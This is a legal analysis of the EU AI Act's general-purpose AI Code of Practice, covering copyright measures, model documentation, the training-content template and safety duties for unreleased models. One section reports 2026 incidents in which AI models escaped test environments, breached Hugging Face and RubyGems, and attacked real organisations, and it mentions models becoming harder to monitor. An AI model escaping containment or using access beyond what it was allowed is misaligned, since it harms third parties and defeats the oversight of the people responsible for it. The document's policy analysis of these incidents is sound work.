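In the second draft, Measure 2.3 required providers to make reasonable efforts to assess whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law. According to Slaughter and May, this included due diligence before signing contracts and, for private datasets, seeking assurances from the supplier. Providers complained that the measure reversed the burden of proof, because in copyright law the rightsholder normally has to show infringement.

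The third draft reduced this to Measure I.2.4. A signatory would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt, for example by looking at the supplier's website. The draft expressly ruled out any commitment to check datasets work by work. In *From Bad to Worse* (2025), CEPIC, the association of picture agencies, complained that developers could now rely on whatever suppliers said about themselves.

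The final chapter omits the measure. COMMUNIA reports that at the last plenary meeting the chair mentioned criticism of it from all categories of stakeholders. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code* counts five measures in the final chapter, where the third draft had six. The only part that remains is a reminder in Measure 1.3 that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have crawled and signatories use.

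Measure I.2.4 would probably have passed the test. The text and data mining exception applies only if rightsholders have not reserved their rights and access was lawful, regardless of who ran the crawler, so a policy to comply with copyright law should cover data bought from others. Checking a supplier's website takes little effort. The second draft's version was more burdensome, and a company could fairly have disputed how much due diligence was proportionate, but that version also served the duty to have such a policy.

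The deletion weakens Meta's accusation by removing one of the providers' main examples of overreach. It also leaves an odd gap, because a signatory that trained only on datasets crawled by independent suppliers would have nothing to do under Measures 1.2 and 1.3, while a competitor that crawled the same pages itself would have to follow both.

### Infringing outputs

A model can reproduce passages from its training data, sometimes word for word. The drafters changed their approach to this with every version. According to COMMUNIA, the first draft proposed measures for the downstream systems that other companies build, which would in effect have required filters on their output. The second draft applied to the model itself and targeted outputs too similar to protected works. The third committed signatories to reasonable efforts to prevent "memorisation" of content to the point where a model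 repeatedly infringes copyright.

Under Measure 1.4 of the final copyright chapter, signatories will implement "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent a model from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". Their terms of service will also prohibit infringing uses. Providers of open-source models need only warn users in the documentation, because a free licence cannot contain such a ban.

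The new text no longer uses the word "memorisation", though Freshfields describes it as a commitment to prevent memorisation. According to COMMUNIA, the chair had said that the drafters were reconsidering the word because it was a technical term without a legal definition. The Munich Regional Court addressed memorisation on 11 November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music authors, in a case against OpenAI about the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was itself a reproduction, and that the mining exception did not cover it because it went beyond analysing data. It also held that OpenAI, not the users who had typed simple prompts, was responsible when ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

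Article 53(1)(c) covers EU copyright law as a whole and mentions opt-outs "in particular". If a provider can itself infringe copyright through its model's outputs, a policy to comply with copyright law has to deal with outputs. The ruling therefore answers the most obvious objection to Measure 1.4, which is that the article deals with opt-outs and training, while outputs are a matter for users. The safeguards pass the first question, and they pass the other two because the company chooses them and they need only be proportionate.

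*Like Company* supports the same conclusion, although it concerns articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web while answering, not memorised training data. According to KIberblick, Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if reusing the articles is part of its business model, or if it fails to take the precautions of a diligent operator. He does not regard every summary as an infringement. The publisher's example was Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary included a pool, with dimensions, that the article did not mention, and Szpunar thinks it probably did not infringe, Rijo reports. In his view, an answer infringes when it follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. The code's phrase "in an infringing manner" allows for this distinction, whereas a general ban on similar outputs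 would not.

The ban in the terms of service has a weaker basis. A policy to comply with copyright law governs the provider's own conduct, and Article 53(1)(c) does not require providers to control their customers' conduct. The ban may help a provider show that it acted diligently, and it adds almost no burden, since most companies already have such a clause. The third draft contained the same requirement. The ban is still closer to good practice than to a detail of the duty in Article 53(1)(c), and Peukert and Castets-Renard could have made it a recommendation.

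The final measure, Measure 1.4, also does less than the Munich judgment might require, because it addresses only a model's outputs. If storing the lyrics in a model is itself an infringement, a provider could comply with the measure by blocking every infringing output and still infringe copyright.

### Complaints from rightsholders

CCIA Europe's most plausible criticism concerns a requirement in Measure 1.5. Signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and give them a way to submit complaints electronically. They must act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder.

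Complaint handling was already in the second draft (Measure 2.11) and the third (Measure I.2.6) before the final text appeared in July. The second draft was broader and let rightsholders complain about the unauthorised use of their works in training. From the third draft on, as Slaughter and May noted, they could complain only that a signatory had broken its commitments under the copyright part of the code. The final text added a duty to act on complaints. The third draft had required companies to provide a channel for complaints and let them refuse unfounded or excessive ones, but it did not specify how they should handle the rest.

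The complaints channel is arguably a detail of having a copyright policy. A company that wants to comply with the law needs to know when its crawlers ignore an opt-out, and the rightsholder is often the first to notice. Many corporate compliance policies include a complaints channel for that reason.

The Code's duty to answer rightsholders looks more like an addition to the AI Act than a detail of the copyright policy the Act requires. EU legislators tend to write out such duties when they want them. The Digital Services Act expressly requires online platforms to have a contact point and a system for handling complaints. Article 89 of the AI Act gives downstream companies a right to complain to the AI Office about a provider of a general-purpose model, but it gives rightsholders no such right. A provider could also have an excellent copyright policy, with regular audits of its crawlers, without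 answering rightsholders' complaints.

The contact point is easier to defend as a simple tool for finding errors. The duty to act on complaints is the only binding provision in the chapter where CCIA Europe's charge is more convincing than the defence. The overreach imposes a modest burden, though a company that trains on billions of pages could receive many complaints and would need staff to decide which are "manifestly unfounded".

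### Did the final chapter get worse?

CCIA Europe said in July that the copyright section had "worsened". Freshfields, which had no stake in the lobbying, also found the final text considerably more demanding than the earlier version. In its reading, firm commitments replaced "best efforts" language throughout the chapter.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Effect on signatories |
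|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude them | Exclude them | Stricter |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts to comply | Comply, if the protocol qualifies | Stricter |
| Information about crawlers | Reasonable measures, such as publication | Publication and automatic notices | Stricter |
| Search engines | Encouragement to protect findability | Encouragement to avoid direct harm to indexing | Looser |
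| Datasets from others | Reasonable efforts to learn about the crawlers used | No measure | Removed |
| Infringing outputs | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards | Stricter |
| Open-source models | Exempt from banning infringing uses | Exempt, but must warn users | Slightly stricter |
| Complaints | Provide a channel | Provide a channel and act on complaints | Stricter |

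Freshfields is right about the direction of the change but overstates its extent. The third draft used "best efforts" only once, for opt-outs. Elsewhere it used "reasonable efforts" or "reasonable measures", and for outputs the drafters replaced one flexible standard with another. The chapter did become more demanding for companies that crawl the web themselves, so CCIA Europe's "worsened" is a fair description from its members' point of view, leaving aside the deletion of the measure on datasets.

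The firmer wording on piracy sites and opt-outs brought the code closer to conditions that copyright law already imposes, so it did not necessarily take the copyright chapter further beyond the Act. Only the changes on crawler notices and complaints required signatories to do more without a clear counterpart in the law.

### The rightsholders' opposite complaint

Rightsholders thought the chapter required too little. CEPIC made seven criticisms of the third draft and concluded that a flawed code was worse than none. It objected that the drafters had dropped a general requirement to train only on lawfully accessed works, giving the impression that anything without a paywall was free to take. It said the word "protocols" implicitly excluded opt-outs in natural language, and it criticised the limitation to repeated infringement because this might suggest that a single infringing output was acceptable.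 It also regretted the loss of performance indicators and of the duty to publish copyright policies.

The final text met some of these objections by dropping "best efforts" and "repeatedly". It did not restore the general requirement of lawful access, the indicators or the duty to publish policies, and it gave rightsholders even less on datasets than the draft they had complained about.

CEPIC's best point concerns reservations written in natural language. If a photographer's website forbids AI training in its terms of use, and a court accepts this as a valid reservation, a signatory whose crawlers read only the agreed protocols would meet its commitment under Measure 1.3(1) but infringe the photographer's copyright. It might also breach the AI Act, because Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for respecting reservations under the Directive, and the Directive does not limit reservations to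 agreed protocols.

Peukert and Castets-Renard were aware of the problem. The chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, that rightsholders may still opt out in any appropriate manner, and that signatories must check national law before they copy anything in a member state. These reservations protect rightsholders in court, but they also make the code less useful to companies, because it only partly explains what they have to do about copyright.

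### Training outside the EU

All the measures on crawling apply to models that a signatory places on the EU market, wherever it trained them. This may be the chapter's most consequential feature for American and Chinese developers. Copyright is territorial, so a copy made in Oregon normally falls under American law, which has no equivalent of the Article 4(3) opt-out. If ignoring an opt-out there breaks no EU copyright rule, it is unclear why a policy "to comply with Union law" should make a company respect it.

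Under recital 106 of the Act, any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright duty regardless of where the copying for training takes place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. The code's extension of the duty beyond the EU therefore has a basis in the Act. But recitals are not binding, so if only the recital extends the duty, it does not legally apply to copying outside the EU. Microsoft's complaint that the code treats recitals as enforceable obligations is stronger here than anywhere else in the chapter.

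Defenders need some support in Article 53(1)(c) itself, and they can find it in the requirement that the policy identify and comply with "a reservation of rights" expressed under the Directive. A French newspaper expresses its reservation in France, on its own website, and a crawler in Oregon can read and comply with it as easily as one in Paris. On this reading, the duty comes from placing the model on the EU market, as all the duties in Chapter V do, and the recital only confirms what the article already allows. This reading also explains why the legislature singled out opt-outs. Most of the leading developers train their models outside the EU, so if the duty covered only training within the EU, its most specific part would hardly affect them.

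A counterargument is that the second half of the sentence only illustrates the first. On that reading, a policy to comply with EU copyright law, "in particular" with reservations, would cover reservations only where EU copyright law gives them effect. One could also expect legislators who wanted to regulate copying outside the EU to say so in an article.

The defenders' reading is somewhat better, because it gives the whole sentence a purpose and agrees with the recital, but a court could decide either way. If it accepted industry's reading, Measures 1.2 and 1.3 would exceed the Act for every model whose training data a company collected abroad. That would be a far larger overreach than the handling of complaints, though the legislature would have made the original mistake.

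*Like Company* is unlikely to resolve this. Szpunar discusses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the Union, but in the part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical, where he reserves the right to refine his views. He also deals with copyright infringement, for which a rightsholder can sue, whereas Recital 106 concerns a duty under the AI Act, which the Commission enforces with fines. The EU can attach conditions to selling a product in its market even when the conduct behind it was legal where it happened. Until the question is resolved, a company that has not signed the code and ignores opt-outs abroad has an arguable defence against a fine, but a signatory has promised to respect opt-outs wherever its crawlers run.

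## Documentation and disclosure

Companies also complained that the code forces them to disclose information about their models, especially parameter counts, computing power, energy use and the sources of training data. This complaint is easier to check than the one about copyright, because two annexes to the AI Act list what a provider has to document. The annexes already require most of the information the companies object to disclosing.

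*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper from the lobby register, criticizes the second draft for demanding parameter counts and details of training infrastructure and energy use. It calls these demands disproportionate and a security risk, but does not include them among its examples of scope creep.

### The form and the annexes

Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, who led the work on transparency, introduced a Model Documentation Form in the third draft. In the final version, signatories may use their own format but must record everything in the form. Boxes beside each item show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies.

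Model providers should give downstream companies the items in the form intended for them without waiting to be asked. They give authorities the items intended for them only when the AI Office requests them, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. Providers don't have to publish anything in the form, though the chapter encourages them to consider publishing some of it.

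The table compares the main items with Annex XI, which covers documentation for authorities, and Annex XII, which covers information for downstream companies.

| Item | Wording in the Act | Wording in the final form | Who receives it | Compared with the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | "number of parameters" (XI and XII) | Total to at least two significant figures, and a size band | Total: AI Office. Band: national authorities, downstream companies | More precise for the AI Office, less for the others |
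| Training process | "training methodologies and techniques", key design choices and their rationale (XI) | Main stages, methods, assumptions and reasons | AI Office, national authorities | Already there |
| Type and source of data | "type and provenance of data" (XI and XII) | Boxes to tick, such as web crawling or user data | All three | Already there |
| Data curation | "curation methodologies" (XI and XII) | General description of cleaning and other processing | All three | Already there |
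| Amount of data | "number of data points" (XI) | Two significant figures, or one | Two: AI Office. One: national authorities | More precise |
| Obtaining the data | "how the data was obtained and selected" (XI) | Methods, annotation, synthetic data, and rights to data from third parties | AI Office, national authorities | More precise, with rights added |
| Training computation | "computational resources used to train the model" (XI) | Two significant figures, or the order of magnitude | Figures: AI Office. Magnitude: national authorities | More precise |
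| Training time | "training time" (XI) | Days elapsed and hardware days, or one of four ranges | Days: AI Office. Range: national authorities | More precise |
| Energy | "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (XI) | Megawatt-hours used for training | AI Office, national authorities | More precise |
| Computation for running the model | Not named | Operations needed for a sample task | AI Office, national authorities | Disputed |
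| Authenticity | Not named | A digital fingerprint or web address, where available | AI Office, national authorities | Added |
| Models it builds on | Not named | Names of any models the provider modified | All three | Added |
| Other released assets | Only the model's licence | Any data or code released, and the licences | AI Office, downstream companies | Added |

Annex XI therefore covers all four subjects of the complaint. The drafters mainly added units and a degree of precision, as is normal when specifying a duty. A company that must document its "known or estimated" energy consumption needs some unit, and megawatt-hours are an obvious choice. If a hardware supplier withholds the figures it needs, the company can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing.

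The added items are harder to justify from the Act's text. Both annexes list what the documentation must contain "at least", which arguably leaves some room for more, but not much, because the Commission's power to amend the annexes would have little purpose if a code could lengthen them at will. Still, the items on authenticity and the names of earlier models help identify the model, as any general description must. The list of released assets goes a little further, but it covers only things the company has already made available.

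The question about rights to third-party data is a stronger candidate for overreach. A licence is arguably part of "how the data was obtained", and the company can skip the question if the answer is already in its public training summary. A critic could reply that the annex covers only the data's origin and leaves its legal status to copyright law. If this is overreach, it adds only a few sentences to a confidential document.

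The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* went considerably further. It required the owner and location of the training hardware, the mix of energy sources and the resulting emissions. It also required the names of organisations that managed data workers, and the number and location of those workers. Annex XI mentions energy consumption and data, but not emissions or data workers. These items would have justified a complaint of overreach, but the drafters had removed them all by March 2025.

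### The cost of running a model

Microsoft's objection to reporting the computing power used to run a model also applies to the final text. Annex XI refers to resources "used to train the model". The second draft had wrongly listed computation for running the model under that heading.

The final form lists the item under energy consumption instead. According to a footnote, the "energy consumption of the model" includes the energy it uses in operation. Because that energy also depends on the hardware and other conditions, the drafters ask only for the number of operations in a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments a language model processes).

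The drafters' reading of this unclear phrase is fair. The annex asks only for the computing resources used in training but puts no such limit on energy, and it lets companies base their energy figures on computing resources when consumption is unknown. Microsoft could answer that the introduction to the whole list refers to the elements of the model and "the process for the development", which suggests that legislators had training in mind. The drafters' reading still seems slightly better, and the burden is small because the company chooses the task.

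### Where the form departs from the Act

The critics largely overlooked their best argument, which is that the code demands more documentation for small, low-risk models than the Act does. Annex XI requires its information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the Act allows thinner documentation for such models. The code requires every signatory that has to document its model to complete every item, however small the model is. Some items allow "N/A", but only where they do not apply or the information is unavailable.

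The form therefore gives signatories less freedom than the annex does on the test's third question, whether the code allows other methods. The practical effect is limited because the recommended lengths for all the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

In other places the form falls short of the Act. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to document a model's testing process and evaluation results. The first two drafts had an entry for this, but the final form has none, and the safety chapter covers evaluations only for models with systemic risk. A signatory whose model has no systemic risk could therefore complete every field and still lack documentation the article expressly requires. Annex XI also includes the technical means for building a model into other products, but the form marks that item only for downstream companies.

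The code requires signatories to answer a downstream company's justified request for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The third draft had required an answer only "in a timely manner". Signatories must also keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after placing the model on the market. The third draft had counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal, which could have meant keeping them much longer. The new period matches the one in Article 54 of the Act for the EU representatives of foreign providers, so the change brought the code closer to the law.

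### Counting parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and their total is the usual measure of its size. Developers of closed models often keep the total secret, since a competitor could use it to estimate what the model costs to run. Annexes XI and XII both list "the architecture and number of parameters", so the Act requires providers to document the number for authorities and give it to downstream companies.

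The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) required providers to give every recipient the model's total number of parameters and the number active when it runs. These can differ because some models use only part of their parameters for each step. Providers would also have had to tell authorities the number and types of layers in the model. The second draft kept both parameter counts but replaced the layer details with a description of how the architecture departed from standard practice.

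The paper Google filed in February 2025 recommends "bands or categories" instead of precise parameter counts, without mentioning that the annexes refer to a number. A month later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included both a total parameter count and a choice of eight bands, from under 500 million to over a trillion, but no longer included the active parameters.

The final form gives some recipients more detail than others. If a model has 73 billion parameters, the AI Office can obtain that figure, while national authorities and downstream companies learn only that it has between 50 and 100 billion.

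On its plain wording, the Act requires more detail about parameter counts than the code's final form does, because "number of parameters" does not naturally mean a range, so the claim that the code goes beyond the Act on this point is wrong. The drafters can defend giving downstream companies a range by citing Article 53(1)(b), which protects trade secrets when a provider informs its customers. Article 53(1)(a) contains no such exception for national authorities, so giving them a range is harder to defend. This may not matter much in practice, since the AI Office can request further information on their behalf.

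The Commission endorsed the code with this arrangement in place. Its August 2025 assessment found that the code was adequate and addressed the documentation duties in both sections of Annex XI, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation.

### Trade secrets

A company may accept that the Act's annexes require a figure and still fear that disclosing it would expose trade secrets. Google warned of economic damage, compromised models and cyber risks in the paper it filed. It also complained that the draft asked about acquiring and processing data, "not just what data was used". Annex XI covers both, so on that point Google's objection is to the Act rather than the draft.

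The Act's treatment of trade secrets depends on who receives the documentation. A provider cannot refuse to give the AI Office required documentation merely because it contains trade secrets. Instead, Article 53(7) places the information under the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which require authorities to protect trade secrets, secure the information against cyberattacks, and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but cannot undo one. The drafters also gave national authorities only rounded figures for the most sensitive items, so fewer offices could leak the precise ones.

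Disclosure to downstream companies raises a different problem because many of them are also competitors. Article 78 mainly addresses authorities and probably does not bind an ordinary customer. The third draft's form nevertheless stated that Article 78 would cover information shared with downstream companies. The final form limits that statement to authorities, although the chapter's introduction still refers to all recipients. A cautious provider would rely on a confidentiality agreement.

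Downstream companies also receive much less. Their version of the form omits training computation, training time and energy, and its questions on data cover little beyond the type, source and curation that Annex XII requires. The objection is therefore partly valid as a criticism of the Act, but the final code gives secrets more protection than the annexes alone do.

### Publishing safety documents

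The code's safety chapter requires signatories with systemic-risk models to give the AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk in general and a report on each model. Under Measure 10.2, they must also publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

The summary of a model report must describe in general terms the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their protections. They do not have to publish a report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an existing one, or a framework summary if all their models count as similarly safe.

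Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office but does not mention publishing. Annex XI describes documents that authorities can request. Of the eight duties, only the training-content summary must be "publicly available". Legislators evidently knew how to require publication, so the fact that they did not require it for safety documents supports the critics.

Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to mitigate a risk, which largely answers the objection that the measure adds to the Act. Where publication is necessary, for example because downstream companies need to know which safeguards to leave in place, Article 55(1)(b) already requires the company to do something similar. The measure would add to the Act if the AI Office treated publication as necessary for nearly every new model, and the text doesn't specify who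 decides whether it is necessary.

Some members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators on the Act, thought the final text had become too weak. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they alleged the Commission had allowed elements on public transparency to be removed at the last minute. They also said the code now narrowed the Act's scope. The claim about scope is hard to accept for safety summaries, because the Act does not expressly require anyone to publish them.

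### The training-content template

The Commission wrote, separately from the code, the template that companies must use to summarise their training content. The paper Google filed also mistakenly listed this template among the code's excessive demands, and warned that it would expose trade secrets. The confusion is understandable, since Article 56(2)(b) lists the summary's level of detail as an issue for codes.

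The European Commission published the template two weeks after the code, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template also binds companies that did not sign the code, and it includes a field for whether the company has signed. Refusing to sign therefore did not exempt Meta from the template, and removing the code's Transparency chapter would not have shortened it.

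Some of the early fears did not come true. Companies that license data from rightsholders state only that they have such licences and what kinds of content these cover. They give the amount of training data as one of three very broad ranges; for text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The paper had called it technically infeasible to say when a company collected data for older models, but for models on the market before August 2025, a company may now leave gaps if it explains why it cannot reasonably fill them.

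Two parts of the template may themselves exceed the Act. The first is the list of domains. For data it has crawled, a company must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled a million domains would have to name 100,000, which fits poorly with recital 107's call for a simple summary in narrative form. But under the same recital, the summary should also help rightsholders enforce their rights, and a publisher can hardly do that without some idea of whose websites the company used.

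The second doubtful part concerns how companies respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Article 53(1)(d) requires a summary "about the content used for training", which does not obviously include a company's methods for excluding content. The Commission justifies these questions by the interests of people whose rights the training may affect, an aim that comes from the recital.

A critic could make a credible claim of overreach on either point, but the claim would be against the Commission. It would also matter more than most complaints about the code, because a provider cannot avoid the template by choosing another way to comply. A provider that leaves the template incomplete can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

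## Unreleased models, company organisation and the list of risks

Outside evaluation was the most disputed part of the code's safety chapter, but critics also objected to duties for models still in development, rules on how companies staff their evaluation teams, and the wording of the list of risks that every signatory must assess. Article 55 of the AI Act mentions development only once, does not cover how companies organise themselves, and names no specific risks.

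### Does the Act cover models in development?

The Act is ambiguous about models that are not yet on the market. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Yet Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. A critic can answer that this covers risks that are caused during development, for example by tampered training data, but appear only once people use the model.

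At least one duty in Chapter V can apply to an unreleased model. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies plan their computing power in advance, so a company may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Lexis+, a legal research service, notes that a separate Commission question-and-answer paper also links some of the providers' duties to the development stage.

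Under the guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run, the main training run that gives the model its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs before it do not count. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, and the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout. A company therefore cannot treat an early version as a separate research project. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

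The code takes the same approach. In recital (a) of the safety chapter, signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Samwald and colleagues turn this principle into three main steps:

- light tests during development, at points the company chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation;
- a full risk assessment, at the latest before release;
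- a decision on whether to continue, because under Measure 4.2 a signatory may proceed with development only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable.

Measure 4.2 is the most intrusive step, since it could interrupt the training of an unreleased model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can continue once it has reduced the risk enough to meet them.

CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project objected that many models in development "will never reach the market". Companies do abandon some models and keep others for their own use, but the objection is weak against the final text, because the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. If Article 3(63) excludes a research model, the code excludes it too, so the disagreement is about what the Act's definition means. The objection is stronger in practice, because companies often start training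 a model without knowing whether they will release it. A careful signatory will therefore assess every large model as if it planned to release it.

Read literally, Article 3(63) would exclude every model until the day of its release, because every model is in development until then. Article 52 would make little sense on that reading. Recital 97 suggests a narrower reading. It limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. A model that a company is training for sale has a commercial purpose from the start, so the narrower reading would not exclude it.

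For such a model, the code's measures on development pass the three-question test. They spell out what a word in Article 55 means, early checks are reasonable because a thief can steal a model before its release, and companies choose their own checkpoints and criteria. For a model that a company never intends to release, the code's defenders can cite little beyond the recital's "always". If the AI Office held a signatory to the code for that kind of model, it would probably be asking for more than the Act requires.

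Critics have a stronger case against the code's requirements on models that do not exist yet. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory estimates when it will first have a model with a higher level of risk than any of its models so far. Under Measure 7.3, it tells the AI Office how it intends to develop its current model over the next six months and how "more advanced models" may differ. The estimate is defensible as part of assessing "possible" systemic risks, because a company that expects a dangerous ability can prepare safeguards in time. But none of the eight duties requires a company to report its development plans, so that part of Measure 7.3 rests at best on the regular reporting in Article 56(5).

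### The AI agents that escaped

In 2026, incidents at several companies made the legal status of unreleased models an urgent question. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google reported in September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise and entered the systems of three real companies.

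According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. CCIA had objected to duties for this kind of model.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office's first requests to leading developers concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether companies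 run their models in environments they cannot break out of.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

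As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. The Commission told her the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model". Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk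 assessment during internal research.

The wording of Article 2(8) mostly favours the companies. It expressly mentions testing and, unlike recital 97, does not require research to be the model's sole purpose. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission, even though the agents attacked real organisations. The Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI, at least, had meant to keep its agent inside one.

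The Commission has better arguments. The exemption covers only the time before release, so it would not apply to any model in these incidents that customers could already use. It may not apply to models used internally, either. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use. According to a summary by Pistillo's employer, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, he reads Article 2(8) as exempting only activities that come before any deployment, internal or external. Apollo acknowledges the difficulty that, for general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market" and omits "putting into service", the Act's term for first use, which can include a company's own.

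Under the European Commission's guidelines, even an unreleased model counts as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A research model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might qualify, but one that has only been used in a security test probably would not.

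The code is much more specific than the Act about incident reporting, and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach no later than five days after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether they keep their commitments. But if a court decided that Article 2(8) exempts tests of unreleased models from the Act, the Commission could not use the code to fill the gap.

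The five-day deadline puts a number on the Act's phrase "without undue delay", but the category of cybersecurity breaches has a weaker basis in the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach that causes none of these is not a serious incident. The code asks for reports on all serious breaches, so it goes somewhat further than Article 55(1)(c).

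The difference matters for incident reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act but that companies may not have to report future ones. The Commission already treats at least some incidents during testing as reportable. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that hosts software packages.

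Microsoft's objection to reporting "near-misses" mostly no longer applies, because the final text does not require an incident report for a near-miss alone. A near-miss can still oblige a signatory to review its safety framework or update its report on a model, and data on near-misses may form part of a report on a serious incident.

### Evaluation teams and Commitment 8

CCIA called the third draft's rules on evaluation teams "highly prescriptive", and Microsoft objected to credentials such as a PhD. Article 55(1)(a) clearly supports some rule on competence, because a company cannot carry out state-of-the-art evaluations without skilled people. Requiring a particular degree would be unreasonable, since some excellent security testers have no degree. The final chapter also requires signatories to describe, in their report on each model, the access and resources their internal evaluators had.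 This is a sensible way to specify the duty to evaluate, because a team with two days and little computing power will not find much, and the AI Office needs to know how far it can trust the results.

Commitment 8 reaches further into a company's structure. Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that satisfies it:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
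- **Ownership:** executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, also manage that risk.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages the risk.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit advises the board on whether the company's measures are adequate.

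Measure 8.2 requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Critics could therefore reasonably object that legislators knew how to regulate a company's organisation but put nothing comparable in Article 55. Samwald and colleagues cite Article 55(1) and recital 114, but only the recital mentions accountability and governance.

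The defence is that somebody has to carry out the duty to assess and mitigate risks, and Article 56(2)(d) lets a code set out procedures for this. If the head of research alone decides whether the company's next model is too dangerous to release, the assessment is unlikely to be worth much. Measures 8.1 and 8.2 are therefore a reasonable way to meet an existing duty. They also leave companies some choice. Signatories that adopt the arrangement above are presumed to comply with Measure 8.1, but others may distribute the responsibilities differently if that suits their structure. Smaller companies can give oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

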